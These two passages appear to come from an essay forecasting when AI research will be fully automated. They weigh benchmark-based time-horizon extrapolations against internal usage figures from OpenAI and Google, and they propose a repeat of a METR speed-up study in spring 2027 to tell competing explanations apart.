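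Evidence about time horizons, by contrast, supports a later forecast. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every 4 months. The forecast would move back by the full 20 months only if the horizon required for full automation stayed the same. A forecaster who had defined that requirement using benchmark tasks would have to restate it in terms of real work too, which would remove some of the delay. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict, and restating the requirement doesn't remove that discrepancy.

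A repeat of METR's study in spring 2027 would help to separate these explanations. If the part of the speed-up above 1 again grows 3.5-fold in six months, as it did under the stricter filter, then by May AI will be speeding up progress by a factor of about 3.4. If a backlog of improvements at Anthropic produced much of the 2026 acceleration, the pace should stay near its November level or fall.
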